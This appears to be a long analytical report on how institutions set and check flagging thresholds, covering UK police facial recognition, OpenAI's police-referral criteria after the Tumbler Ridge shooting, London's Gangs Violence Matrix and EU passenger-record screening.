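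The ICO has also audited individual forces and found that they complied with data protection law more often when using live facial recognition than when searching stored photographs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Describing its audits of two Welsh forces, the ICO (2025) explained that it examines governance, such as staff training and how long police keep images, and does not assess the technology in detail. A force could therefore do well in such an audit while using a national threshold that is too low.

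The government consulted on new legislation from December 2025 to February 2026. The Home Office responded that November in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), promising a statutory framework and an independent oversight body. The body would take over the work of several existing watchdogs and could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Independent tests for bias would be compulsory. These are still plans. Compulsory testing alone would not have prevented the reversal, because the laboratory had found the bias before the police lowered the threshold.

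### Why live cameras are different

British police have been more cautious with live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to satisfy itself that its software was unbiased. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the software, NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police also uses. According to ID Tech Wire, it produced no false positives at a threshold of 0.64 and one at 0.62. At 0.58 and below, Black people were significantly more likely than others to be wrongly matched. (These numbers can't be compared with the thresholds for the database, because each algorithm has its own scale.)

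According to the factsheet, both forces use settings with no significant difference between groups, at which the software recognises 89% of the wanted people who pass the cameras. The police therefore accept that live cameras will miss about one wanted person in nine. In the laboratory, the database software missed only about one in twelve at its strictest setting, although it would probably miss more with real crime images.

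Thresholds for live facial recognition are also easier to check. The UK government's official log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), lists the threshold used at Holyhead (0.64), the number of faces scanned and the number of incorrect alerts.

Essex Police paused its live facial recognition deployments after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Essex may have responded differently partly because live errors happen in front of the people they affect. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says police detained him for 30 minutes after a live camera wrongly identified him, and he took the Metropolitan Police to court. Someone whose photograph wrongly appears in a database search may never find out. Pausing was also less disruptive for Essex, because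 a force can put its camera vans away and carry on with other work, whereas the higher database threshold left investigators across the country with fewer possible suspects.

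## When do AI companies report users to the police?

British police forces choose the thresholds for their own searches, but when someone describes an attack to a chatbot, the company that runs it decides whether to report it to the police. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had to explain its procedure in unusual detail because in 2025 it banned a user without telling the police, and she killed eight people in February 2026.

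### From a conversation to a referral

OpenAI notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its April 2026 policy statement, *Our commitment to community safety*. Automated systems, including classifiers and blocklists, first scan what users write and do. When these systems flag a conversation or an account, trained staff review it in context, along with the user's earlier behaviour. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case to investigators, who rate the risk against structured criteria.

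The software therefore applies one threshold and people apply two more, a lower one for a ban and a higher one for a referral to the police. The cost rule supports the higher threshold for referrals because a referred user may face arrest, and OpenAI can't take back a name once the police have it. A banned user loses access to a chatbot and can appeal.

A case has to pass the software's threshold before it can reach the police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people who are planning violence discuss it with a chatbot. The software flags 800 of them and staff refer a quarter of those, so the police hear about 200. If staff loosen their criteria and refer half, the police hear about 400. Changing the referral criteria would not affect the 200 people the software never flagged. A lower automated threshold would catch some of them, but it would also flag many more novelists, worried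 parents and people upset by the news, and the same staff would have to read all the flagged conversations.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account, and Van Rootselaar later opened another.

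On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant, five pupils aged 12 and 13, and herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, where he and three other ministers met them on 24 February. The ministers left the meeting "disappointed" and said they expected concrete actions within days, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

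Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, replied in a letter that staff who reviewed the account in June 2025 "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. The attack was still almost eight months away, so the staff were right on the ordinary meaning of "imminent". Even careful reviewers will miss people who talk about violence long before they commit it if the test requires imminence.

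It is harder to judge whether the danger was credible without the conversations, which OpenAI refused to share with the provincial government, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. More of them should soon become public. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, the San Francisco judge hearing lawsuits over the shooting, refused to seal the passages quoted in the victims' court papers and allowed only narrow redactions. She has yet to decide about the complete logs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Readers will know what Van Rootselaar did next, which the reviewers did not. They also won't see similar conversations by users who never hurt anyone, and judging the threshold fairly requires knowing how many of those there were.

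### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI had loosened its criteria before the letter. O'Leary wrote that the company had revised them "several months ago" with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

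Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer. The shooting was only 16 days before the letter, so "several months ago" must mean before the shooting. In that case, the company did not loosen its criteria in response to these deaths, unlike American child protection agencies, which loosened theirs after publicised deaths. Expert advice can also be a good reason to lower a threshold. But OpenAI hasn't published the evidence behind the advice, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts had learned something about how attackers talk or had simply recommended more caution. The company also had other reasons to be cautious. The law firm Edelson, which now represents Tumbler Ridge families, had filed a first wrongful death suit against it in August 2025 (Edelson, 2026).

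If the new criteria covered the June account and were in force before 10 February, staff could have found the account by reviewing the company's recent bans for violence, a short list of users whom reviewers had already picked out. The police learned of the account only after the shooting. OpenAI seems to have left an old decision not to act in place after the rule behind it had changed, the opposite mistake to that of the watchlist officials, who were slow to remove old names.

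Looser criteria could not have helped with Van Rootselaar's second account, because OpenAI found it only after her name became public. The company's system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. In the letter, O'Leary promised to strengthen that system and to periodically reassess the thresholds that automated systems use to detect violence. She did not say whether those thresholds would be raised or lowered. The ministers had told OpenAI that no community should have to face such a tragedy, and a review that starts from that demand is much more likely to lower them.

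OpenAI's public wording has also loosened. In its earlier post *Helping people when they need it most*, the company wrote that it "may refer" cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" to the police. By April 2026, it was promising to notify the police of an imminent and credible "risk of harm". A risk is easier to find than a threat, and the harm no longer has to be serious or physical, although serious harm is still the test for starting a deeper investigation.

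Both versions include the word "imminent", but OpenAI says it would now refer an account that it banned almost eight months before the attack. Reviewers must therefore be reading the word more broadly than they did in June 2025, or inferring imminence from weaker signs. The watchlist's "reasonable suspicion" standard can loosen in the same way.

### Who decided against a referral?

The families' lawyers blame executives more than the written criteria. *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (Associated Press, 2026) reported an early lawsuit in March, and seven families sued in San Francisco in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported that 30 more people who were at the school on the day of the shooting, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed complaints on 2 September.

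The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. In the September complaints, they add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision. They make that claim "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but have no first-hand knowledge of it. British Columbia, which sued on 21 September, also alleges that leaders overruled the safety team. It bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

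Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. He also denied that politics or public relations play any part in such decisions. He did not say whether investigators had recommended a referral. The Journal's account of a debate among a dozen employees suggests that opinion was divided.

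The two accounts call for different remedies. In Kwon's account, staff applied a written standard that was too strict, which the company has since rewritten. If the plaintiffs are right that executives overrode the people who apply the standard, looser criteria would not stop them from doing so again. Until a missed case becomes public, a company can have reasons to prefer a high threshold, because reporting users takes staff time and may frighten customers who confide in the product. U.S. Bank likewise kept its threshold high to save on staff.

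Altman apologised to the town in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. In a motion on 7 December to dismiss the lawsuits, its lawyers argued that the company differs from a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. They also pointed out that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

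Those figures help OpenAI answer the charge that ChatGPT assisted her, but they also raise questions about its monitoring, since a reviewer might want to know about a user whose prompts ChatGPT refused 1,800 times. In the same motion, the lawyers described her complaining about ChatGPT's guarded answers after updates in autumn 2025, months after the ban. By the company's account, nobody there knew at the time that she had returned.

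### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of that year, according to the company post quoted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether referrals rose after the criteria changed or after the shooting.

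OpenAI's regular statistics, published on its *Trust & transparency* page, don't include the number of referrals for violence. For January to June 2026, the page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments and 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit. That is about 63,000 child exploitation reports a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals. The difference is understandable because an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent conversation is at most a clue to what someone may do later.

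For a company with hundreds of millions of users, 200 referrals a quarter is about one user in a million, or fewer, so even the loosened threshold is high enough that very few people reach it. The referrals may still be inaccurate, because people who are about to attack someone are also extremely rare.

OpenAI wrote that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but it did not say how many had led to an arrest, a charge or a finding that the user was harmless. It linked to two news reports as support, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information about the farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic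 tag and an order to stay away from his son.

The referral may have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, investigators can't easily tell a plan from fiction, or see whether the chatbot led the conversation. If he is innocent, he spent almost two months in custody because of a false positive. Judging by the dates, the authorities detained him around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

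There is little public evidence on how many conversations OpenAI's staff have to read. The company has referred to "a small team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. If that is still true, lowering the automated threshold could leave urgent cases waiting in a longer queue. OpenAI hasn't said how many conversations its software flags for violence, or how long a reviewer spends on each.

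OpenAI does publish such estimates for another classifier. In November 2026 it released a new tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse, which it estimated would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones. A flagged image would therefore be about twice as likely to contain abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). This gain comes from better information. Accuracy is harder to measure for violence, because a reviewer can see what an image shows but can't tell from a conversation what the user will do. OpenAI could still count how many flags its reviewers dismiss, and ask the police what came of each referral.

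### Ending chats and guessing ages

In the October post, OpenAI also announced measures that fall well short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears fixated on violence, and the company may pause the account if this happens several times. Wrongly ending a chat does little harm, so it makes sense to require weaker evidence for it than for a police referral. Other limits involve no threshold. ChatGPT will give everyone, including historians, less detail about past mass attacks, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (OpenAI, quoted in Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

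OpenAI's age prediction works more like the other systems in this comparison. It uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether a user is under 18, and moves those it classifies as minors into a more restricted version of ChatGPT. Misclassified adults can lift the restrictions by proving their age to Persona, a verification company. The harm is small and reversible, which is a good argument for a low threshold. The argument is less persuasive for adults who accept the restrictions because they don't want to prove their age to a second company.

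OpenAI gave no figures on how many adults it wrongly treats as minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI could easily publish a minimum count, because every adult who proves their age to leave the teen version is a known false positive.

### A legal duty to report

When Eby read OpenAI's letter in February, he called its promises "cold comfort" and said the companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds". He wants one minimum threshold for every AI company in Canada. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, made a similar argument to Bond, contrasting self-regulation with a requirement to report violent threats.

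Van Rootselaar's conduct supports the case for a common reporting standard. According to OpenAI's court filing, she told ChatGPT that she would use another AI model after it gave her a series of cautious answers, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. If each company sets its own threshold, a dangerous user can move to the company that reports least.

Parliament would still have to decide how much evidence triggers a duty to report. If it had copied OpenAI's old standard of credible and imminent planning into law, the company could have made the same decision in June 2025 and complied. A much lower standard, backed by heavy penalties, could lead to the over-reporting that Takáts described in banking.

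The right threshold also depends on what the police can do with a report. Suppose a missed attack is 999 times as bad as a needless police visit. If the police could prevent every attack they heard about, the cost rule would justify a referral at a risk of 0.1%. If they could prevent only one in ten, each referral would have a tenth of the expected benefit, and the threshold would rise to about 1%. In June 2025, officers would have had to find grounds to act against a teenager almost eight months before she attacked anyone, and then keep watching her. Eby is convinced that the shooting "could have been prevented". A referral would have given the police a chance to prevent it, but nobody can say how likely they would have been to succeed.

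Instead of imposing a duty to report, legislators could require companies to publish how many conversations their software flags, how many users they ban and refer to the police, and what the police find. This would give legislators the numbers they need to choose a threshold, without pushing companies to report harmless people. A company could publish poor results and change nothing, much as the New York immigration office did while sending its quarterly reports. Even so, the figures should come first, because legislators can't sensibly decide whether there should be more referrals without knowing whether one in two or one in 50 uncovers a real danger.

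In February, O'Leary promised the ministers transparency about OpenAI's reporting to the police. By December the company had published one quarterly total. It plans to release its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027, and another every six months. According to Rijo, OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the error rate of its age predictions.

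When the ministers met OpenAI, Canada's privacy law did not require companies to report threatening behaviour to the police. Solomon said then that he would let the company explain its changes before turning to legislation. He said several AI safety bills were in preparation, including an update to the privacy law, but gave no date for the update. British Columbia has asked the federal court in San Francisco for damages and for an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. An American judge could therefore end up ruling on the company's reporting threshold for Canadian users.

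## Which checks have worked?

A check has worked if it made a lasting change to how many people a system flags, or which ones. There must also be evidence that the check caused the change, since lists shrink for other reasons too. The *Velesaca* settlement changed almost nothing, as ICE's New York office went on detaining almost everyone. The 2023 rule on identifying details probably shortened the US terrorist watchlist, but nobody can tell from the public figures by how much. British police chiefs raised their threshold for face matches, which cut the number of possible matches by three-quarters, but they reversed the decision a month later.

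A check can pass this test without improving anything, because an order can also push a threshold too high. A check can also make a list longer, as when auditors found suspects missing from the terrorist watchlist and the FBI added them.

### How London police listed people as gang members

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, created the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots, which began when police shot dead Mark Duggan. David Cameron's government blamed gangs for orchestrating the riots and declared a "war on gangs", and the Matrix was running by early 2012. According to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*, no later review, including the force's own, could confirm that gangs were responsible.

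Each of London's 32 boroughs kept its own version of the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Violence Matrix (SCL, *Met Police's use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998*, 2018). Officers recorded an alleged gang member's name, date of birth and home address, and whether the person was a prolific firearms offender or carried knives. Software then calculated a "harm score" from arrests, convictions and other intelligence, including social media use (Privacy International, *UK Information Commissioner issues enforcement notice against Metropolitan Police Gangs Violence Matrix*). The score gave each person a traffic-light rating, with green for those least likely to commit or suffer violence.

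The score ranked people already on the Matrix, but a low score did not keep anyone off it, and some people on it had a score of zero. Officers added people they judged to belong to a gang, and other bodies could see the result. Critics feared that the label would follow people when they dealt with social services or applied for help with housing.

### The order of 2018 and the removals

Amnesty International complained to the ICO, the data protection regulator, in October 2017. In November 2018 the ICO issued a legally binding enforcement notice that gave the police six months to comply. According to OnLondon's *Met Police slammed for multiple and serious failures*, the ICO had found that the police applied the Matrix inconsistently and had lacked "effective central governance" for several years. The ICO accepted that the police had a valid reason to keep such a database.

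A month later the mayor, Sadiq Khan, published the *Review of the MPS Gangs Violence Matrix*, which he had promised voters in 2016. It made nine recommendations, which the police had to carry out by the end of 2019. The reviewers called the Matrix a necessary tool because people committed less crime, and were victims of less, after being listed. Part of that fall could have happened anyway, since police tend to list people when they are in most trouble. The reviewers also found that young Black men were overrepresented on the Matrix relative to their likelihood of offending or becoming victims.

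In the summer of 2019 the police reassessed everyone in the green band and removed 488 people for whom they no longer had evidence of a gang link. (BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix* gives a lower count.) By February 2020 the whole list had shrunk 31% to 2,676 people, according to Mayor of London's *Mayor's intervention results in overhaul of Met's Gangs Matrix* (2020), which implies an earlier total of about 3,900. The green-band removals account for roughly 40% of the fall, and the mayor's office did not explain the rest.

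The mayor's office and the police also checked what happened to the people they had removed. Most had no criminal charges in the six months before removal or the six months after. The best available test of a threshold is to look at the people whose treatment depends on it, and this check came close to that. The result is imprecise, because "most" could mean 51% or 95%, and incomplete, because many violent offences never lead to a charge. But agencies that keep such lists rarely publish results like this, and it suggests that the police had listed many people to little purpose.

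The ICO confirmed that the police had met the terms of its notice. Its influence is hard to separate from the mayor's, because the mayor's reviewers had recommended reassessing the green band and the ICO could compel the force to act. Together they clearly caused much of the reduction. The share of Black people on the list stayed at about 80%. Among the 339 people whom police added between May 2018 and October 2019, it was 66%, down from 83% in 2018, but a small number of new entries changes the overall share slowly.

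### Liberty's lawsuit and the replacement

The civil liberties group Liberty then took the Metropolitan Police to court over the Matrix. In 2022 the force removed nearly two-thirds of the people still listed. If the list had not grown since early 2020, that left at most about 900 people. The force announced a settlement that November (Metropolitan Police, *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues*, 2022). It had already committed to a complete redesign.

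The police abolished the Matrix on 13 February 2024 instead of redesigning it. They kept the data for another year so that people could ask what the Matrix had contained about them, and then deleted it, as the Home Office minister Sarah Jones confirmed to Parliament in *Gangs* (2025).

The Matrix's replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people by the seriousness of their recorded offences and covers all violence, gang-related or not. Ffrench and Whitfield, who criticise the new tool, acknowledge that it is more systematic, that people are listed for a limited time and that the police do not share the listings with partner agencies. The table compares the two tools, using figures from the mayor's office and a Metropolitan Police response to a freedom of information request.

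| | Matrix, 2018 | Matrix, after the removals of 2019 | Violence Harm Assessment, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listed | about 3,900 | 2,676 | 1,413 |
| Share who are Black | 80% | 81% | 67% |
| Share under 18 | 14% | 6% | 29% |
| Number under 18 | about 540 | about 160 | 413 |

The police now list far fewer people than in 2018, but more than twice as many children as after the reforms of 2019. The new tool's wider scope may explain the rise in children, since many violent teenagers belong to no gang. The new tool listed 1,490 people in December 2023, probably more than were left on the Matrix after the cuts of 2022. Both facts matter in judging the lawsuit, as does the closure of the Matrix. Ffrench and Whitfield add that the police have been unable to say why two-thirds of the people on the new list are Black.

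Local police commands can suggest that headquarters remove someone from the new list. They had made five such suggestions when the force answered the information request, and headquarters had accepted all of them. Five suggestions can't do much to keep a list of about 1,400 people accurate, so the time limits matter more.

### Europe's screening of air passengers

The second case concerns a much larger system. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send each EU country the passenger name records (PNR) of everyone who flies between it and a country outside the EU. These booking records include the itinerary, contact details, baggage and payment method. According to Forget (2025), in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*, the European Parliament accepted the directive after long negotiations, in the aftermath of the January 2015 attack on the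 magazine *Charlie Hebdo*.

A national Passenger Information Unit runs passenger records through software before the plane lands or leaves. The software checks passengers against police databases and flags bookings that fit set criteria, such as an oddly long and expensive route, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay. Staff review every hit and either discard it or pass it to the police or another authority. Loosening a criterion flags more bookings, just as lowering a threshold would.

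The European Commission (2020) published the rates for the first two years.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers whom the software flagged | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers whom staff passed on | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Hits that staff rejected | about 84% | about 81% |

In 2019, the software flagged 5,900 of every million passengers, and staff rejected about 4,800 of those matches. Some of the rejected matches were harmless travellers who had the same name as a wanted person. Staff thought the other 1,100 matches worth pursuing, but those passengers were not necessarily dangerous, so the number of rejected matches is a minimum count of the false positives.

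The share of passengers flagged more than doubled in a year. The Commission pointed out that it was still tiny and said the system "deliver[s] targeted results". But the share flagged will look small in almost any screening programme, because nearly all passengers are harmless.

### What the judges required

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the law in 2017. The Belgian Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them in June 2022. Its ruling, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), upheld the directive but read strict limits into it.

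Officials must set the criteria in advance. This rules out machine-learning systems that change the criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review. The judges reasoned that if nobody can explain why a program flagged a passenger, staff can't check the hit properly and the passenger can't contest it. The criteria must cover facts in a passenger's favour as well as facts against. They must not disadvantage people of a particular ethnicity or religion, even if their wording is neutral. Officials must also review the criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false positives.

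The judges set equally strict requirements for the human review. Staff need clear and objective rules for checking a hit, and must record what they did. They may pass a name on only if something in the case supports a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities should prefer the reviewer's. A passenger who goes to court must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, unless that would threaten state security. The judge must be able to see them in every case.

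A third group of limits concerned whose data governments could collect and keep. Many governments also wanted to screen flights within the EU, which make up about 75% of the total, according to Forget. The judges allowed a country to screen all of these flights only while it faces a terrorist threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The screening must be for a limited period and subject to binding review by a court or an independent body. Countries without such a threat may screen only selected routes. After six months, officials may keep a passenger's data only if there is objective evidence of a risk.

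The judges read the Commission's data as showing that staff had rejected at least five in six hits, though the rounded percentages for 2019 give slightly less. They accepted so many errors because human reviewers would catch them, and wrote that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on that review. The cost rule partly supports them. Looking at a booking and discarding it does the passenger little harm, so a low threshold is reasonable for the software if the review is good. But the judges did not set a maximum rate of false positives, and Europe has no agreed numerical threshold for reasonable suspicion either.

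The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, interprets the ruling more strictly in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive*. It says the facts used to target travellers should support a reasonable suspicion before the software runs. This is hard to reconcile with a system meant to find people whom nobody yet suspects.

### What governments changed

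Three months after the ruling, a Council of the EU paper for member states cited "strong operational reasons" to go on screening flights within Europe. The Commission assured the European Parliament that governments were complying, though at different speeds, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*. But in March 2025 the data protection board still saw a "substantial lack of implementation efforts".

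Austria made the clearest reduction. In a parliamentary debate, a speaker credited the Greens, then in the governing coalition, with ending the storage of data from flights within Europe, and believed their conservative partners would have kept it (Austrian Parliament, 2023).

Belgium changed its law to limit what officials can do with a passenger's record, but it kept the widest part of the system. In October 2023, the Constitutional Court's *Judgment 131/2023* struck out the use of passenger data to monitor activities of interest to the intelligence services and to combat illegal immigration. It also prohibited self-learning software, required staff to review hits within 24 hours, and required an independent body to approve later searches of the data.

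But the same judges found that Belgium faced a genuine terrorist threat, so it could go on screening all flights within the EU, as well as trains and buses. Forget, a Brussels lawyer who writes from the Ligue's side of the case, notes that the official threat level was then 2 out of 4, or "medium". The judges also cited Belgium's small size, its central position and its many international institutions, none of which is likely to change. In May 2024 the Belgian parliament passed a law that requires the threat to be reassessed only every three years. Parliament used the same threat to justify keeping all passengers' data for five years.

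The EU judges set the level of danger at which a government may screen every passenger, but left governments to make the initial decision about whether it had been reached. Belgium treated a medium threat as enough. The data protection board generally recommends reassessing the choice of flights within six months, and it rules out keeping every passenger's data for more than six months.

Germany screens only selected routes within the EU. In August 2022 the newspaper taz reported that Germany's federal police would have to cut their analysis drastically. But the number of passengers in the system rose from 125.7 million in 2023 to 153.7 million in 2024, according to heise online's *BKA*. The increase may be due only to more people flying.

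German reviewers seem to reject a smaller share of hits than reviewers across the EU did before the ruling. Comparing passengers with police databases produced 207,409 hits in Germany in 2024, and staff confirmed about 90,000 of them, according to the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*. They therefore rejected about 57%, compared with more than 80% across the EU in 2018 and 2019. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the EU rate is an average for many countries and the German rate excludes hits from criteria, which may well be less accurate than matches with a named suspect. German police made 1,525 arrests through the system in 2024, fewer than two for every 100 confirmed database hits, although a hit can also lead to a milder measure, such as an identity check.

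The ruling has had some lasting effect on the law. In December 2024, the EU adopted a regulation on collecting passengers' identity data. The data protection board considers the regulation's criteria for choosing flights within Europe consistent with the ruling. Austria's change suggests that the ruling reduced the number of harmless people flagged there, but the evidence from Belgium and Germany is too weak to support the same conclusion, so the overall effect is unknown.

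### Seven kinds of check compared

The table gives the best case for each kind of check, judged by its effect on who is flagged.

| Kind of check | Best case | Size of the effect | How long it lasted | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External audit | FBI nominations to the terrorist watchlist | Investigations with unlisted subjects fell from 15% to zero | At least until the 2014 audit | Fairly strong, but the change added people |
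| Retroactive review of a whole list | No Fly List, 2006–07 | From 71,872 records to 34,230 | About three years | Strong |
| Individual redress | Listed US persons who complained to DHS TRIP, 2021–23 | 88 of 268 removed | Unknown | Strong for those 88, with no sign of a wider effect |
| Class or group litigation | Liberty's challenge to the Gangs Matrix | Nearly two-thirds of the remaining names removed in 2022 | Until a new tool replaced the Matrix in 2024 | Moderate, because the mayor also wanted changes |
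| Regulator's order | ICO notice on the Gangs Matrix, 2018 | 31% fewer people by early 2020 | Until the Matrix closed in 2024 | Fairly strong, though shared with the mayor's review |
| Published cut-points | PATTERN, the federal prison tool | Outsiders could challenge a change within weeks | Publication continues | Weak, with no measured effect on who was flagged |
| Mandatory expiry | FBI removals after closing a case | Most of 8,130 removals in three years | Rule still in force at the 2009 audit | Moderate, because many removals were late |

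The cases differ too much to rank the checks, and comparing only the best example of each makes them all look more effective than they are. Litigation has a weaker record than Liberty's case in the table suggests. In *Latif*, Americans on the No Fly List won an explanation, but the case did not raise the standard for listing them. *Velesaca* did even less for immigrants in New York. Audits also have a mixed record. Laboratory tests of British face-matching software led to the largest threshold change in any of these cases, but the change lasted a month.

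### What the successful checks had in common

In the No Fly List review and the reassessment of the Matrix, officials had to reconsider a defined group of names whether or not anyone had complained. The FBI's rule on closed cases required much the same, one case at a time. Such reviews also reach people who never find out that they are listed, while redress depends on people knowing or guessing that they are, which is why only 268 listed US persons used it in almost two years.

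Someone outside the unit that kept the list usually set the terms. A White House committee clarified the criteria for the No Fly List, and the ICO and the mayor gave the police deadlines. This probably also made removals easier to approve, because an official following an order is less likely to be blamed if a removed person later attacks someone.

Success also depended on counting the right thing. The Matrix reviewers could compare the size and make-up of the list before and after, and the police began to publish figures every quarter. But someone with the power to act still has to correct any failures the figures reveal. Nobody in ICE's New York office had to change a decision because of its quarterly figures.

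Checks lasted longest when the people under pressure could not undo them alone. British police chiefs raised their face-matching threshold on their own authority and later lowered it the same way. The Belgian parliament could decide for itself that a medium threat justified screening everyone. London's police, by contrast, knew that putting 488 people back on the Matrix would show up in their published figures and could bring the regulator back.

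### Did the pressure fade first?

Sceptics can object that checks succeed only when officials have already stopped worrying about missed cases. Such an agency would shorten its list anyway, and an auditor or judge would get the credit. The No Fly List fits this account fairly well. By the time officials reviewed it, almost five years after the September 2001 attacks, the public was complaining about harmless passengers who couldn't fly. After the attempted bombing in December 2009, the government loosened the criteria for listing people and the list grew again.

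London's experience is harder to explain this way. When the police shortened the Matrix in 2019, Khan was calling knife crime and violence his "number one priority" and had raised council tax to pay for 1,300 more officers. The police insisted that the Matrix saved lives. They had also run it for years without effective central control, so there is little reason to think they would have reassessed the green band unprompted.

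In London, false positives had begun to harm officials too. Amnesty had publicised them, the ICO had found serious breaches of the law, and the mayor had made an election promise. When false positives do more harm to officials, officials prefer a higher threshold, even if they fear missed cases as much as before. A check can therefore succeed under political pressure if it creates some opposing pressure.

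The sceptics have a stronger case about which names officials removed. London's police removed people with the lowest scores, and American officials moved most of the doubtful No Fly entries to a list for extra searches, where they were still watched. These decisions were the least likely to bring blame. None of the checks in the table is known to have made an agency release a large group of people it still considered moderately dangerous, even where the evidence against them was thin. Most of the 488 people removed in London also stayed out of trouble for at least six months. If one of them had committed a notorious murder that summer, the police would have found it much harder to leave the other 487 off the list.

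## Who should set the threshold?

Controlling a threshold involves at least five tasks, although arguments about who should control it usually treat them as a single decision. Someone has to estimate how accurate the system is, judge how much worse a missed case is than a false positive, and set the threshold based on those two judgements. Later, someone has to approve changes to the threshold and hear complaints from the people it affects.

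One body can choose the cost ratio and another can do the statistics. The kidney allocation study *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* separates these jobs by reporting results for seven cost ratios, from 0.1 to 9, fixed in advance. A reader who disagrees with the study's main ratio can look up the results for another without redoing the statistics.

Once a cost ratio is public and the scores are calibrated, choosing the threshold is mostly arithmetic. A ratio of 99 gives a threshold of 1%. An agency that wants 0.5% must either show that its scores are too low or ask for a ratio of 199. If the ratio is secret or nobody has set one, the agency can lower the threshold without saying whether it believes the scores are too low or the ratio should be higher.

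Institutions seldom do this unprompted. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the best threshold for medical treatment in 1975, but *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* finds that doctors and researchers have generally not based their thresholds on it. Institutions would probably publish a ratio only if a law required it.

### The case for each controller

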